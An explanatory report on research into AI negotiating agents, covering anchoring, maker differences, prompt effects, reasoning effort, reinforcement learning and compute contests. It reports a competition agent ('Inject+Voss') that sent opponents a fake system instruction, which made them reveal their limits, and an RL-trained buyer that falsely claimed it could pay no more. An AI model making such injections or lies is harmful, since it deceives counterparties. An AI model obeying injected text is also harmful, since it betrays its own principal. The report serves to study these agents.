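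Opening offers predicted final prices closely. After scaling both by the available surplus, Ríos and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1 would mean that a higher opening always went with a higher final price). They interpret this as anchoring, a bias in which the first number mentioned pulls later judgments towards it. Part of the correlation arises because the final price cannot normally exceed the seller's first ask. Still, the result fits o3's success in the Yale tournament. If opponents mistakenly treat an extreme opening as evidence of the item's value, an agent that opens at three times its minimum can get a better price.

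The main price comparison uses only one pair of limits and 20 games per pairing, so small differences between models may be noise. The gap between the best and worst models is more credible because it appeared in all three games.

### Why did the weaker agent lose?

When two language models bargain with each other, the result shows which did better but not why. The loser may have misread its opponent, bargained badly despite having good information, or met an unusual opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the models with a simulated opponent whose behaviour is fully specified. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, 13 agents each took part in the same 1,800 negotiations.

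The simulated opponent has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It comes in six varieties. Some respond mainly to the agent's latest moves and others mainly to their own hidden limits. Some drop reliable hints in their messages, while others reveal little. Two harder varieties add random noise or use pressure tactics. An agent that does well against opponents that drop hints, but no better than average against those that reveal little, is probably using the hints. In some negotiations no deal is possible, which tests whether the agent walks away when it should.

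Because the researchers know how the opponent works, they can calculate a near-optimal strategy and break an agent's shortfall into three parts. They let the agent play normally, then replay the same negotiations twice, once after giving it the exact odds of each type of opponent and once after telling it the opponent's type. Suppose a buyer's agent gains an average of $90 on its own, $100 with the odds and $115 when told the type, while the near-optimal strategy gains $130. The agent lost $10 to poor inference, $15 to uncertainty that good inference could not remove, and $15 to playing poorly even when it knew the opponent's type.

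Private information protects the weaker side in a bargain. A more capable model threatens that protection if it is better at inferring the information, but not if it simply plays more steadily.

Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible. They differed in how much surplus they got, how well they used the opponent's hints, how accurate their beliefs were and how well they kept to the rules. A firm that compared them only by how many deals they closed would see almost no difference. The method is limited because the simulated opponent follows a fixed policy, so it cannot learn an agent's habits and exploit them, as a capable rival might.

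### What leaderboard rank predicts

When the gap between two models is large, their public ranking is a fair guide to which will get the better deal. The Qwen2.5 models and GPT-3.5 lost to DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, and payoffs generally rose with LMArena score in all three games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports the same pattern with real goods in Project Deal, where agents running Anthropic's larger model got better prices than those running its smallest.

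General benchmark scores are a poor guide to which of two similarly ranked models will bargain better. According to Ríos and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have close scores on general benchmarks, yet one bargained much better than the other. A single score also can't show that a model is better in one role than the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller of the six models but clearly underperformed as a buyer. In the Yale tournament, DeepSeek-V3 was third among buyers and last among sellers. As a buyer, it did slightly better than GPT-4.1 at about a seventh of the price. A firm that only buys should therefore look at buyers' results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that differences between providers can outweigh differences in capability.

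A weak model can also learn to bargain without becoming more capable in general. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When it was buying from o3-mini, its share of the surplus rose from 11% to 36%, and it closed more deals. The same training made a larger version of Qwen3 too stubborn as a seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. Anyone using this method therefore has to check how often negotiations fail as well as the prices.

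OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released successors to the models in these comparisons, and GPT-3.5 was already outdated when researchers used it as the weak side. Some of the failures are probably less common now. Buyers' agents in the consumer simulation exceeded their budgets in up to 12% of cases, but no buyer in the Yale tournament made a losing deal in more than 0.4% of the negotiations where no good deal existed. The comparison is rough, because the Yale prompts told agents to check every price against their limit before acting.

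Newer models are less likely to have closed the gap in how agents divide the surplus. The 2026 benchmark still found large differences in surplus among agents that almost always reached a deal. The leading model has certainly changed, so o3's win in a simulation of 2025 models is a poor reason to choose it today.

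## What else decides who gets more?

A firm that chooses the top-ranked model still has to write the agent's instructions, and the other side's agent may run on another company's model that bargains quite differently. The instructions and the opposing model can each move the price about as much as a difference in capability can.

### Nine models and one supply contract

The most useful evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, in which Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They used a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each company. One agent represents a seller that makes a product for $30 a unit, and the other represents a shop that sells it for $60. The agents negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. Only the shop's agent knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40), and each round of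 delay shrinks the deal's value at rates both agents know.

Economists have solved this game, so Liang and Xu could compare the agents with perfect players, who would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The agents took almost three. They still reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, not counting losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus.

More capable models captured more of the total surplus. When models bargained with copies of themselves, flagships captured 98.9% of it and baseline models 91.0%. The baseline models also agreed to losing deals in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. Most of these losing deals came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Of the nine models, these two are the oldest and the only ones that do not reason before answering, so the experiment does not show whether age or the lack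 of reasoning explains the errors.

Most of the losses came from mistakes about expected revenue, which only the buyer has to estimate. Suppose the shop expects demand for 80 units, give or take ten, and orders 80. A weak agent may multiply 80 by $60 and expect $4,800. But the shop sells fewer than 80 units when demand is low and can't sell more than 80 when demand is high, so its revenue averages only about $4,560. If the agent agrees to pay $4,700, it expects a $100 profit, but the shop loses $140 on average. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. A simple program that checks the expected profit before signing would catch these errors, and Liang and Xu think firms using weak models need one.

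Slow bargaining could cancel out the flagships' advantage. With each round of delay, a side lost between 10% and 60% of the deal's value. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took the most rounds and kept 50.8% of the possible surplus, less than any baseline model. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79.3%, the most of all nine models. Agents exchange messages in seconds, so few principals would lose this much by waiting in practice.

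### Differences between makers

Capability explained the size of the surplus much better than how the buyer and seller split it. The table shows the buyer's average share when each model bargained with itself.

| Maker | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% | 70% |

These shares are hard to interpret because a buyer that takes 91% from a copy of itself may be a strong buyer or may be facing a weak seller. Liang and Xu therefore also paired the three flagship models with each other, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The next table gives the buyer's share, and the seller keeps the rest.

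| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini 3 Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Of the three flagship models, Qwen3-Max got the most as a buyer against every seller and kept the least as a seller against every buyer. Against a Gemini 3 Pro buyer, the seller of the $300 laptop would get about $391 with GPT-5.2 as her agent and $342 with Qwen3-Max. None of the three models took more than half of the surplus in both roles against its rivals. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller.

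The flagships' reasoning and offers suggest why. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its cost and let the buyer set the pace of the bargaining. The differences between makers remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so these habits do not depend on conversation. But results for some individual models did change without chat. The buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 42% to 51%, while results for Google's two better models shifted in the sellers' favour. Liang and Xu do not know whether the habits come from the training text, the human feedback or the safety training.

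When both models came from the same maker, the stronger one took more. GPT-5.2 got about 65% of the surplus when it sold to GPT-5-mini and 52% when it bought from it, which narrowly passes the test of bargaining dominance. As a seller, it did this partly by holding out almost half a round longer. Swapping the roles of these two models changed the buyer's share by 17 percentage points, and swapping the roles of two rival flagships changed it by 7 to 18.

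Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker predicts the division better than its capability rank does. The data support this well for OpenAI, whose three models all fall between 38% and 42%. The support is weaker for Alibaba, whose models differ by 39 points, more than the 30 points between the Alibaba and OpenAI averages. A firm would learn more by testing the exact pair of models it expects in a negotiation than by knowing who made them.

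### Patience that the principal can choose

The strongest influence on the split was patience, the discount factor that the prompts gave each agent. Liang and Xu varied patience, capability tier, the level of demand and who offered first. Together, these four factors explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. The calculation leaves out the model's maker, and much of the remaining variation probably comes from chance, since the same two models can reach different deals under identical conditions.

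Patience still had a large effect on the split. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus. When these were reversed, it got 71%. Rubinstein's formula predicts a larger gap in the same direction, with equilibrium shares of 13% and 91%. All nine models settled on less extreme splits than these, which protects a principal who cannot wait.

An agent's patience is set in its prompt, whereas the patience of two people bargaining face to face depends on their circumstances. A firm that needs chairs by Friday loses nothing while its agent exchanges ten messages with a supplier in a minute. No natural rule converts the firm's daily cost of delay into a discount rate per message, so the firm can choose whatever rate gets the best price, much as a manager might tell a human buyer to act as if there were no hurry.

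Liang and Xu gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 against an opponent at 0.9, then calculated what a principal with a fixed true discount factor would have earned in each case. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9, which fits the theoretical prediction that agents earn more by pretending to be patient. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine earned the most as sellers if the prompt also gave 0.9. As buyers, though, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 and GPT-5-mini $234 from this, in a game where the whole surplus is at most about $2,160. Less patient buyers settled about a third of a round sooner, which is too little to explain gains of that size.

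The gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results. Both agents also saw both figures and accepted them as true. In a real negotiation the supplier would not see the firm's prompt, and an agent's claim to be patient would be as hard to check as a claim about a rival offer.

An agent whose prompt doesn't specify its patience still bargains as if it had a particular level of patience. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) inferred the implicit patience of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, from the prices it agreed to. They told each agent the other's limit, kept the buyer's value constant and varied the seller's cost. The seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as expected in theory when patience does not change. The formula can therefore be used to infer patience from a price.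 For example, if the laptop sells for $420, the seller gets 60% of the surplus. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.67 if the agents are equally patient, they know each other's limits and the seller offers first.

Deng and colleagues then told an agent that it was busy and would accept a slightly worse price to finish quickly. The price moved against it and its estimated discount factor fell. A principal who writes "please sort this out quickly" may therefore get a worse price without meaning to make a concession. The model they tested is long out of date, and they offer the method as a way to test newer models, not as a judgment of them.

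### Leverage that agents do not use

Better reasoning ought to help an agent work out what the other side wants and use that knowledge to get a better deal. Two studies suggest that agents often manage the first step but fail at the second.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had its own secret weights for how much each term mattered. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer cares most about fast delivery would offer it in return for a higher price.

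In experiments by Cosentino and colleagues, giving only the seller a list of the buyer's priorities improved the buyer's result and worsened the seller's. The sellers gave the buyers what they wanted and asked for too little in return, even though the agents' private reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and accurately. Sharing information with both sides raised their combined result only slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 on a scale where each side's ideal deal counts as 1. Requiring agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer made single moves look more strategic but did not improve the final deals. The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for the main experiments and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

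The final deals followed the first price mentioned much more closely than the agents' own valuations. Ríos and colleagues found the same pull towards opening offers in simpler price haggling. This pull would also help explain Gemini 3 Pro's success with extreme first offers. A principal whose weaker agent names an ambitious price first might therefore do better than one whose stronger agent waits for the other side's offer, at least until agents learn to ignore the first number.

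Agents also seem to overlook how strong their own position is. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in negotiating the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The typical human pair settled at $230,000. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, so the seller gained nothing above the minimum. Some sellers' agents also revealed their minimum early, although the instructions forbade it.

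Shah and colleagues then gave one side either good alternatives and plenty of time, or poor alternatives and a deadline. With full details of the house, the typical price was $235,000 for GPT-4.1-nano and $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. o4-mini sold the house for $226,300 from a strong position and $235,000 from a weak one. In bargaining theory, an outside option can have no effect when the deal on the table is better, but nothing in the theory explains why a weak position would earn more than a strong one.

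These results imply limits on what extra agents can achieve. A buyer might use forty agents to find a better offer elsewhere, then lose the benefit because the agent that negotiates still haggles the same way as before.

Shah and colleagues also say that better models are not better at negotiating. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because all four models were small, came from one company and dated from 2024 and 2025.

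### Warm agents and ruthless ones

The effect of instructions is clearest when every agent runs on the same model. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The agents met in a round-robin of more than 180,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a gap in model capability cannot explain who won.

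Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents closed more deals. They also earned more points in the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides can trade one term for another. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents earned less and dominant ones earned more. An agent could get better terms and still earn less overall because it lost too many deals, like the laptop seller who held out for $450.

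One entrant called its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it that fairness did not matter, "only winning". According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to earn much. Their readiness to leave resembles the human habit of refusing unequal offers. An opponent that cared only about money would have stayed for any price better than no deal. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible.

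Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that such a party may put up with cold or disrespectful treatment. The competition also tested only single encounters. The link it found between warmth and results is a correlation, so prompts that mention empathy may also have been better in other ways.

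The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before every negotiation by setting out its goals, the importance of each term and the point at which it would walk away. In effect, its prompt was an instruction to spend more test-time compute. "Inject+Voss" used a cruder method, sending its opponent a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Opponents complied and revealed their limits. This agent was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which counted towards the final ranking. A poor impression might not matter to a principal making a single sale.

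Competition from rivals hurts a hard bargainer further. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports on a November 2026 tournament in which nine kinds of negotiating software competed for a limited number of buyers. In it, an agent trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer sales once rivals competed for the same buyers. An agent of the same design trained alongside rivals avoided this problem, but it failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data. Neither weakness would have appeared in a one-on-one test.

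### The person who writes the prompt

Deals may not become more alike if everyone's agent runs on a similar model. *Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found at least as much variation in deals between agents as in deals between people. Participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy or sell a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with their agent's gains, and they could test prompts as often as they liked before submitting them.

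Outcomes varied with who had written the prompt, even though all participants had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Personal characteristics such as gender, personality and negotiating experience explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, according to Imas, Lee and Misra in *Agentic Interactions*, the slides from a talk on the study. A numerical summary of the prompt's wording explained 63%. The prompt was the agents' only information about the people they represented. People bargaining in person most often split the $4,000 evenly. The gender gap in human negotiations reversed when agents bargained, according to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on the talk, also titled *Agentic Interactions*.

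Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". It could matter as much as a compute advantage, and money does not buy it in the same way. A person with a cheap model and a well-tested prompt might beat a richer opponent who wrote only two sentences of instructions. According to the slides, better models also made "not much of a difference". The car sale involved a single price, so a better model could not enlarge the surplus, which is how capability helped most in the supply contracts. In Project Deal, by contrast, Anthropic found that people's instructions mattered little compared with the choice of model. Participants answered interview questions instead of writing and testing a strategy, which may explain part of the disagreement.

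### Will better models remove these differences?

Some of these effects may fade with newer models. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was the least reliable model in the supply-contract study. So a current model might not end a negotiation over the same insults or reveal its limit to an opponent posing as the system.

The differences between makers show no such trend. In the supply contracts, the gap between OpenAI's and Google's buyer shares was about 5 points for baseline models, 10 for mid-tier models and 16 for flagships. The gap widens much more when Alibaba is included. These models, like the six that Ríos and colleagues compared, show no sign of converging on one best way to bargain. Liang and Xu expect differences between makers to last, while the exact shares and the ranking change with each release.

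Patience should matter more as agents improve, because perfect players respond to it much more strongly than current models do. The flagship models show little sign of this so far. When rival flagships bargained, moving from the least to the most favourable patience setting raised the buyer's share by about 35 points. The rise was 31 points when all nine models bargained with themselves, and it is 78 points in the equilibrium. If later models close the gap to the equilibrium, a principal who cannot wait will lose the protection that comes from today's agents drifting towards even splits.

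Bronevetsky's notes suggest that differences between principals may shrink if developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because such an agent would attend more to what its principal wants and less to how the prompt expresses it. But the experiment gave every participant the same goal. Real buyers differ in how much they want the car, how soon they need it and how much risk of losing it they will accept, and the prices a more faithful agent negotiated would reflect those differences.

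## Does more computation by the same model improve the deal?

A principal who has chosen a model and written its instructions can still decide how much the model computes in each negotiation, often through a reasoning effort setting that many providers now offer. The effect of this test-time compute is hard to separate from capability, because the models that reason most are usually also the newest. The most useful experiments therefore vary only how much a single model computes.

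### One model at three levels of effort

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, GPT-5.2 bargained 720 times at low, medium or high effort and reached a deal every time.

| Effort | Rounds to a deal | Possible value captured, ignoring delay | Possible value captured, after delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
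| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning shortened the talks by about 0.4 rounds, which raised the value left after delay. It did not significantly change the total value of the contracts or how the two sides split it. Differences in the buyer's share as large as those observed would appear about one time in nine even if effort had no effect. Going from medium to high effort did not significantly speed up the talks.

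The medium-effort figures in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* are the same as those for GPT-5.2 against itself in the main experiment, so both sides probably used the same reasoning effort. This limits the result, because equal effort could cancel out any edge that extra reasoning would give one side.

### Reasoning on one side only

In a better test by Liu, Chen and colleagues, buyers' agents haggled over 128 Amazon products, four times each, against the same seller. The seller ran on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. Five models played the buyer, each with and without reasoning. The score in the last column is the buyer's average gain as a percentage of the surplus. A failed negotiation counts as zero, and a bid above the buyer's budget loses 100 points.

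| Buyer's model | Deals closed (off → on) | Share of surplus in completed deals (off → on) | Score (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% → 92% | 43% → 44% | 35 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86% → 92% | 33% → 33% | 26 → 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% → 78% | 40% → 35% | 29 → 23 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58% → 67% | 13% → 17% | −6 → 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% → 67% | 5% → 9% | −22 → −1 |

Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by about five points. Roughly two thirds of that came from closing more deals, and a sixth from no longer bidding above its budget. The price in completed deals hardly changed. The buyer would pay about $414 for the laptop without reasoning and $412 with it. The two weakest models gained more because they had been making more blunders. gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, did worse when it reasoned.

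In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues varied both the model and the number of reasoning tokens. Using a more capable model reliably improved bargaining results, but increasing the reasoning budget did not.

One reason may be that the agents Cosentino and colleagues studied were better at identifying the other side's priorities than at using them as leverage. The researchers conclude that the agents could not make one concession depend on another over several turns. Longer reasoning about the other side's wishes would not give them that ability.

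### When reasoning enlarges the total

Reasoning helps much more in games where a good deal is hard to find. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of the same model against each other on three such games in English, German and Italian. In one, two agents discuss how to divide some books, hats and balls, and then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If the lists conflict, both get nothing. GPT-5 scored 87.9 out of 100 on the English version with reasoning and 32.3 without it.

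Across the games, reasoning improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% but made it cost nearly five times as much. A version of Meta's Llama 3.3 adapted for reasoning, however, did worse than the ordinary version in all three English games.

These scores depend on the players' joint results, and in one game the score falls when one player benefits much more than the other. The scores therefore show that reasoning can help two agents avoid wasting value, as it did for the buyers who closed more deals, but not that the side that reasons more takes a larger share.

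### Extra steps before each message

Principals can also use compute on software around the model. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business school's negotiation course. Each model played once on its own and once with two added steps. One step kept a record of what each side seemed to want, and the other set a goal and tactics for the round.

In a job-offer case with several terms to trade, the added steps raised the normalised total for two copies of GPT-4.1 from 0.805 to 0.895, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.754 to 0.860. GPT-5, the strongest model, rose only from 0.960 to 0.970, a difference that could be due to chance. Pairs of business students averaged 0.874. The added steps also narrowed the gaps when different models played each other, so here extra test-time compute partly made up for a weaker model.

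In negotiations over price alone, GPT-5 had little room to use the added steps. It bought a property from students in 68 negotiations and took an average of 60.3% of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues found that the added steps raised its share, but not significantly. In the cases with several terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated correctly 80% of the time without the added steps and only 57% of the time with them, perhaps because it had more text to keep track of.

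Another way to use more compute is to draft several offers and choose the best. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues had groups of three agents trade coloured chips, which each agent valued differently. A "refined" agent drafted candidate trades and then picked one after more deliberate reasoning. Its surplus was not significantly different from that of an agent with a simple prompt. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old, but a newer model would also gain from choosing among drafts only if it could tell which one the other side would accept.

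### Rehearsing against a simulated opponent

Liu, Wang and colleagues used compute to plan each message in repeated negotiations with the same opponent. Before sending a message, their agent thinks of five strategies and drafts a message for each. Another copy of a language model reads the record of past negotiations and plays the opponent, so the agent can simulate the rest of the negotiation from each draft. The agent then sends the draft that led to the best simulated result.

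The table shows how much each method changed the score of an agent haggling over a price, compared with the same model answering directly.

| Model and role | Longer thinking | Simulated opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 as buyer | −0.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3 as seller | +11.2 | +18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as buyer | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as seller | −1.5 | +2.8 |

Claude's gains are small relative to their margins of error of 1.5 to 2 points, but Qwen3's are large. Liu, Wang and colleagues also asked the models to do all the drafting and simulating in one long chain of reasoning. That usually helped less, and Qwen3 gained only 2.6 points as a buyer. So how the agent used its compute mattered more than how long it thought.

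The method depends on knowing the opponent. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the possible loss from planning against a simulated opponent grows in proportion to the simulation's errors, and their simulation became more accurate as the record of past talks grew. Someone selling one laptop to a stranger has no such record, but a retailer that negotiates with the same suppliers every quarter does, and could use its data and computing power to get better prices.

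### Practice before the talks begin

Developers can also use compute to let a model practice. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training changes it towards whatever earned the most reward. This makes the model more capable, but in a narrow way.

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B buyer on 802 products, against a seller running on the untrained model. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, with zero for no deal and −1 for bidding above its budget. The buyer soon learned to open with much lower bids, then went so low that sellers kept walking away. It raised its bids a little to close more deals. Later in training it lowered them again, but by then it had learned to keep sellers talking and reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

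The trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in completed deals, up from 24% before training. Its score was 77, almost twice the 40 that GPT-5.4 reached with high reasoning effort. In one example, a buyer could spend up to $56 on a beauty product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the product for $30, after falsely telling the seller that it could go no higher. Nothing in the reward discouraged this bluff.

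The result has two limitations. First, the seller in the main test was the same model the buyer had practised against. When the seller ran on GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the trained buyer's score fell to 41, still more than double the 18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. It also closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 (75% against 91%). Second, no seller was trained in response to this buyer. A seller trained against it might learn to ignore a $10 opening bid.

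It is also unclear how much of the gain came from persuasion and how much from the low opening offer. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of sellers trained by reinforcement learning, points out that answering this kind of question would require all agents to start from the same fixed offer.

Training can also make an agent worse at capturing surplus. Bergemann and colleagues first used imitation training to teach small models to hold out for good terms, then trained them with reinforcement learning against a fixed strong opponent. The models closed more deals but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues blame a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting. Liu, Chen and colleagues penalized their buyer for any bid above its budget and rewarded it more for every dollar saved, and it improved on both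 deals closed and surplus.

### Why search wins at chess and not at haggling

In chess and Go, more computation during play reliably makes a program stronger. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined trained networks with a search through possible continuations. Search can replace some training in such games, according to earlier work summarised in *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026).

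Poker also involves hidden information, so hidden information alone does not explain why bargaining differs. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, worked out parts of its strategy on a supercomputer during play and beat four leading poker professionals in 2017. Language models may also benefit from more computation. In *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, the blogger weyxie tested three Anthropic models on toy games meant to study poker reasoning. All three played badly without reasoning. With reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 played close to the equilibrium and improved as they computed more, while the small Haiku 4.5 still played badly.

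In two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, and more computation brings a program closer to that strategy. In bargaining, the other side can always refuse, so the most that any strategy can guarantee is what the bargainer would get without a deal. To do better, the bargainer has to guess how its particular opponent will respond.

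Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that in their negotiation games no strategy is best against every opponent, and that for any strategy there is an opponent against which it earns only a tiny fraction of what was possible. An agent could send so many different messages that any strategy almost never sends some of them, and an opponent might agree to a good price only after receiving one of those. Such an opponent is contrived, but there are less extreme cases. For example, a seller might cut the price only for a buyer who mentions paying in cash, and the buyer can't discover this by thinking longer beforehand. When the researchers paired seven styles of prompt, such as "fairness valuing" and tit-for-tat, none was best against all the others.

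Private information is also harder to reason about in a sale than in poker. A poker program has a full list of the cards in the deck and can calculate the odds of each hand, but a seller's agent doesn't have the odds that a buyer will pay $500 for a laptop. It has to ask questions, make offers and see how the buyer responds.

A bargaining agent also cannot simply make many attempts and keep the best, because it cannot take back offers it has sent. That method works for programming contests, where a judge scores every attempt. Liu, Mang and colleagues show that if a system makes two sets of independent attempts at a task, one ten times as large as the other, the larger set contains the best attempt 10 times out of 11.

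Outside options also limit what an agent can gain, even with perfect play. If the buyer knows that another shop sells the same laptop for $380, the seller's agent can gain at most $80, however much computation it uses.

### What one more percentage point is worth

On a $200 surplus, one percentage point is worth $2, so extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2 for each point it gains. Each effort level should be compared with the one below it, rather than with no reasoning. In the supply-contract game, GPT-5.2 might be worth running at medium effort but not at high effort, where the further improvement was too small to detect.

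Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that on coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. The table shows how many points of the surplus the extra reasoning would have to win to cover the same $0.97 increase in a negotiation, though the actual increase may differ because a negotiation uses a different amount of text.

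| Surplus | Value of one point | Points needed to cover $0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.20 | 4.9 |
| $200 | $2 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.01 |

GPT-5.4's total gain from reasoning, about five points, would just cover its cost on a $20 surplus. On a large contract the cost hardly matters, but it is unclear whether more effort gains anything.

A principal would find it hard to judge from experience whether more computation improved the deal. Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as a credence good, something whose value the buyer cannot assess even after using it. For coding, they recommend starting at the lowest effort and increasing it only when a check shows the attempt failed. In bargaining, a program can check whether a deal broke the principal's limit, but not whether the seller would have accepted $20 less. A firm with thousands of similar negotiations could run some at each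 setting and compare average prices, but someone buying one laptop could not.

### A contest that burns half the surplus

The analysis so far has held the other side's spending on compute fixed. If both sides can get a larger share by using more compute, each has a reason to respond to the other's spending. Economists model situations like this with the Tullock contest. The version here is an illustration and does not describe how agents have behaved.

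Suppose the buyer and seller of the laptop each spend money on compute, and each gets a share of the $200 equal to its share of the total spending. If the seller spends s and the buyer spends b, the seller's profit is

200 × s / (s + b) − s

If the buyer spends $50, the seller does best by also spending $50, which earns her $100 of the surplus and leaves her $50 after paying for compute. Spending $60 would leave her $49.09, and spending $40 would leave her $48.89. The buyer faces the same choice, so both spend $50. They split the surplus evenly, as they would have with no spending, but use half of it to pay for compute. If both could commit to spending $1, each would keep $99.

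Cheaper compute gives a bargainer an advantage in this game. If the seller pays half as much per unit as the buyer, both end up spending about $44, but the seller gets twice as much compute and two thirds of the surplus. After compute costs, the seller keeps about $89 and the buyer about $22.

The experiments on reasoning effort do not look like this contest. GPT-5.4's share of completed deals rose by one point when it went from no reasoning to a lot, whereas a contestant that raised its spending from a tenth of its rival's to the same amount would go from 9% of the surplus to 50%. Reasoning that helps agents find better terms also increases the total surplus, while spending in the contest reduces it.

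Training is a better example of this contest. It raised the Qwen3-30B buyer's share of the surplus from 24% to 84%, a gain large enough to make sellers want to train their agents too. Each firm could spread the cost over thousands of sales, so the waste per laptop would be far below $50. But if the sellers' training cancelled out the buyers', both sides would have paid for training and the price could end up close to where it started.

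## What happens when agents trade real goods for real people?

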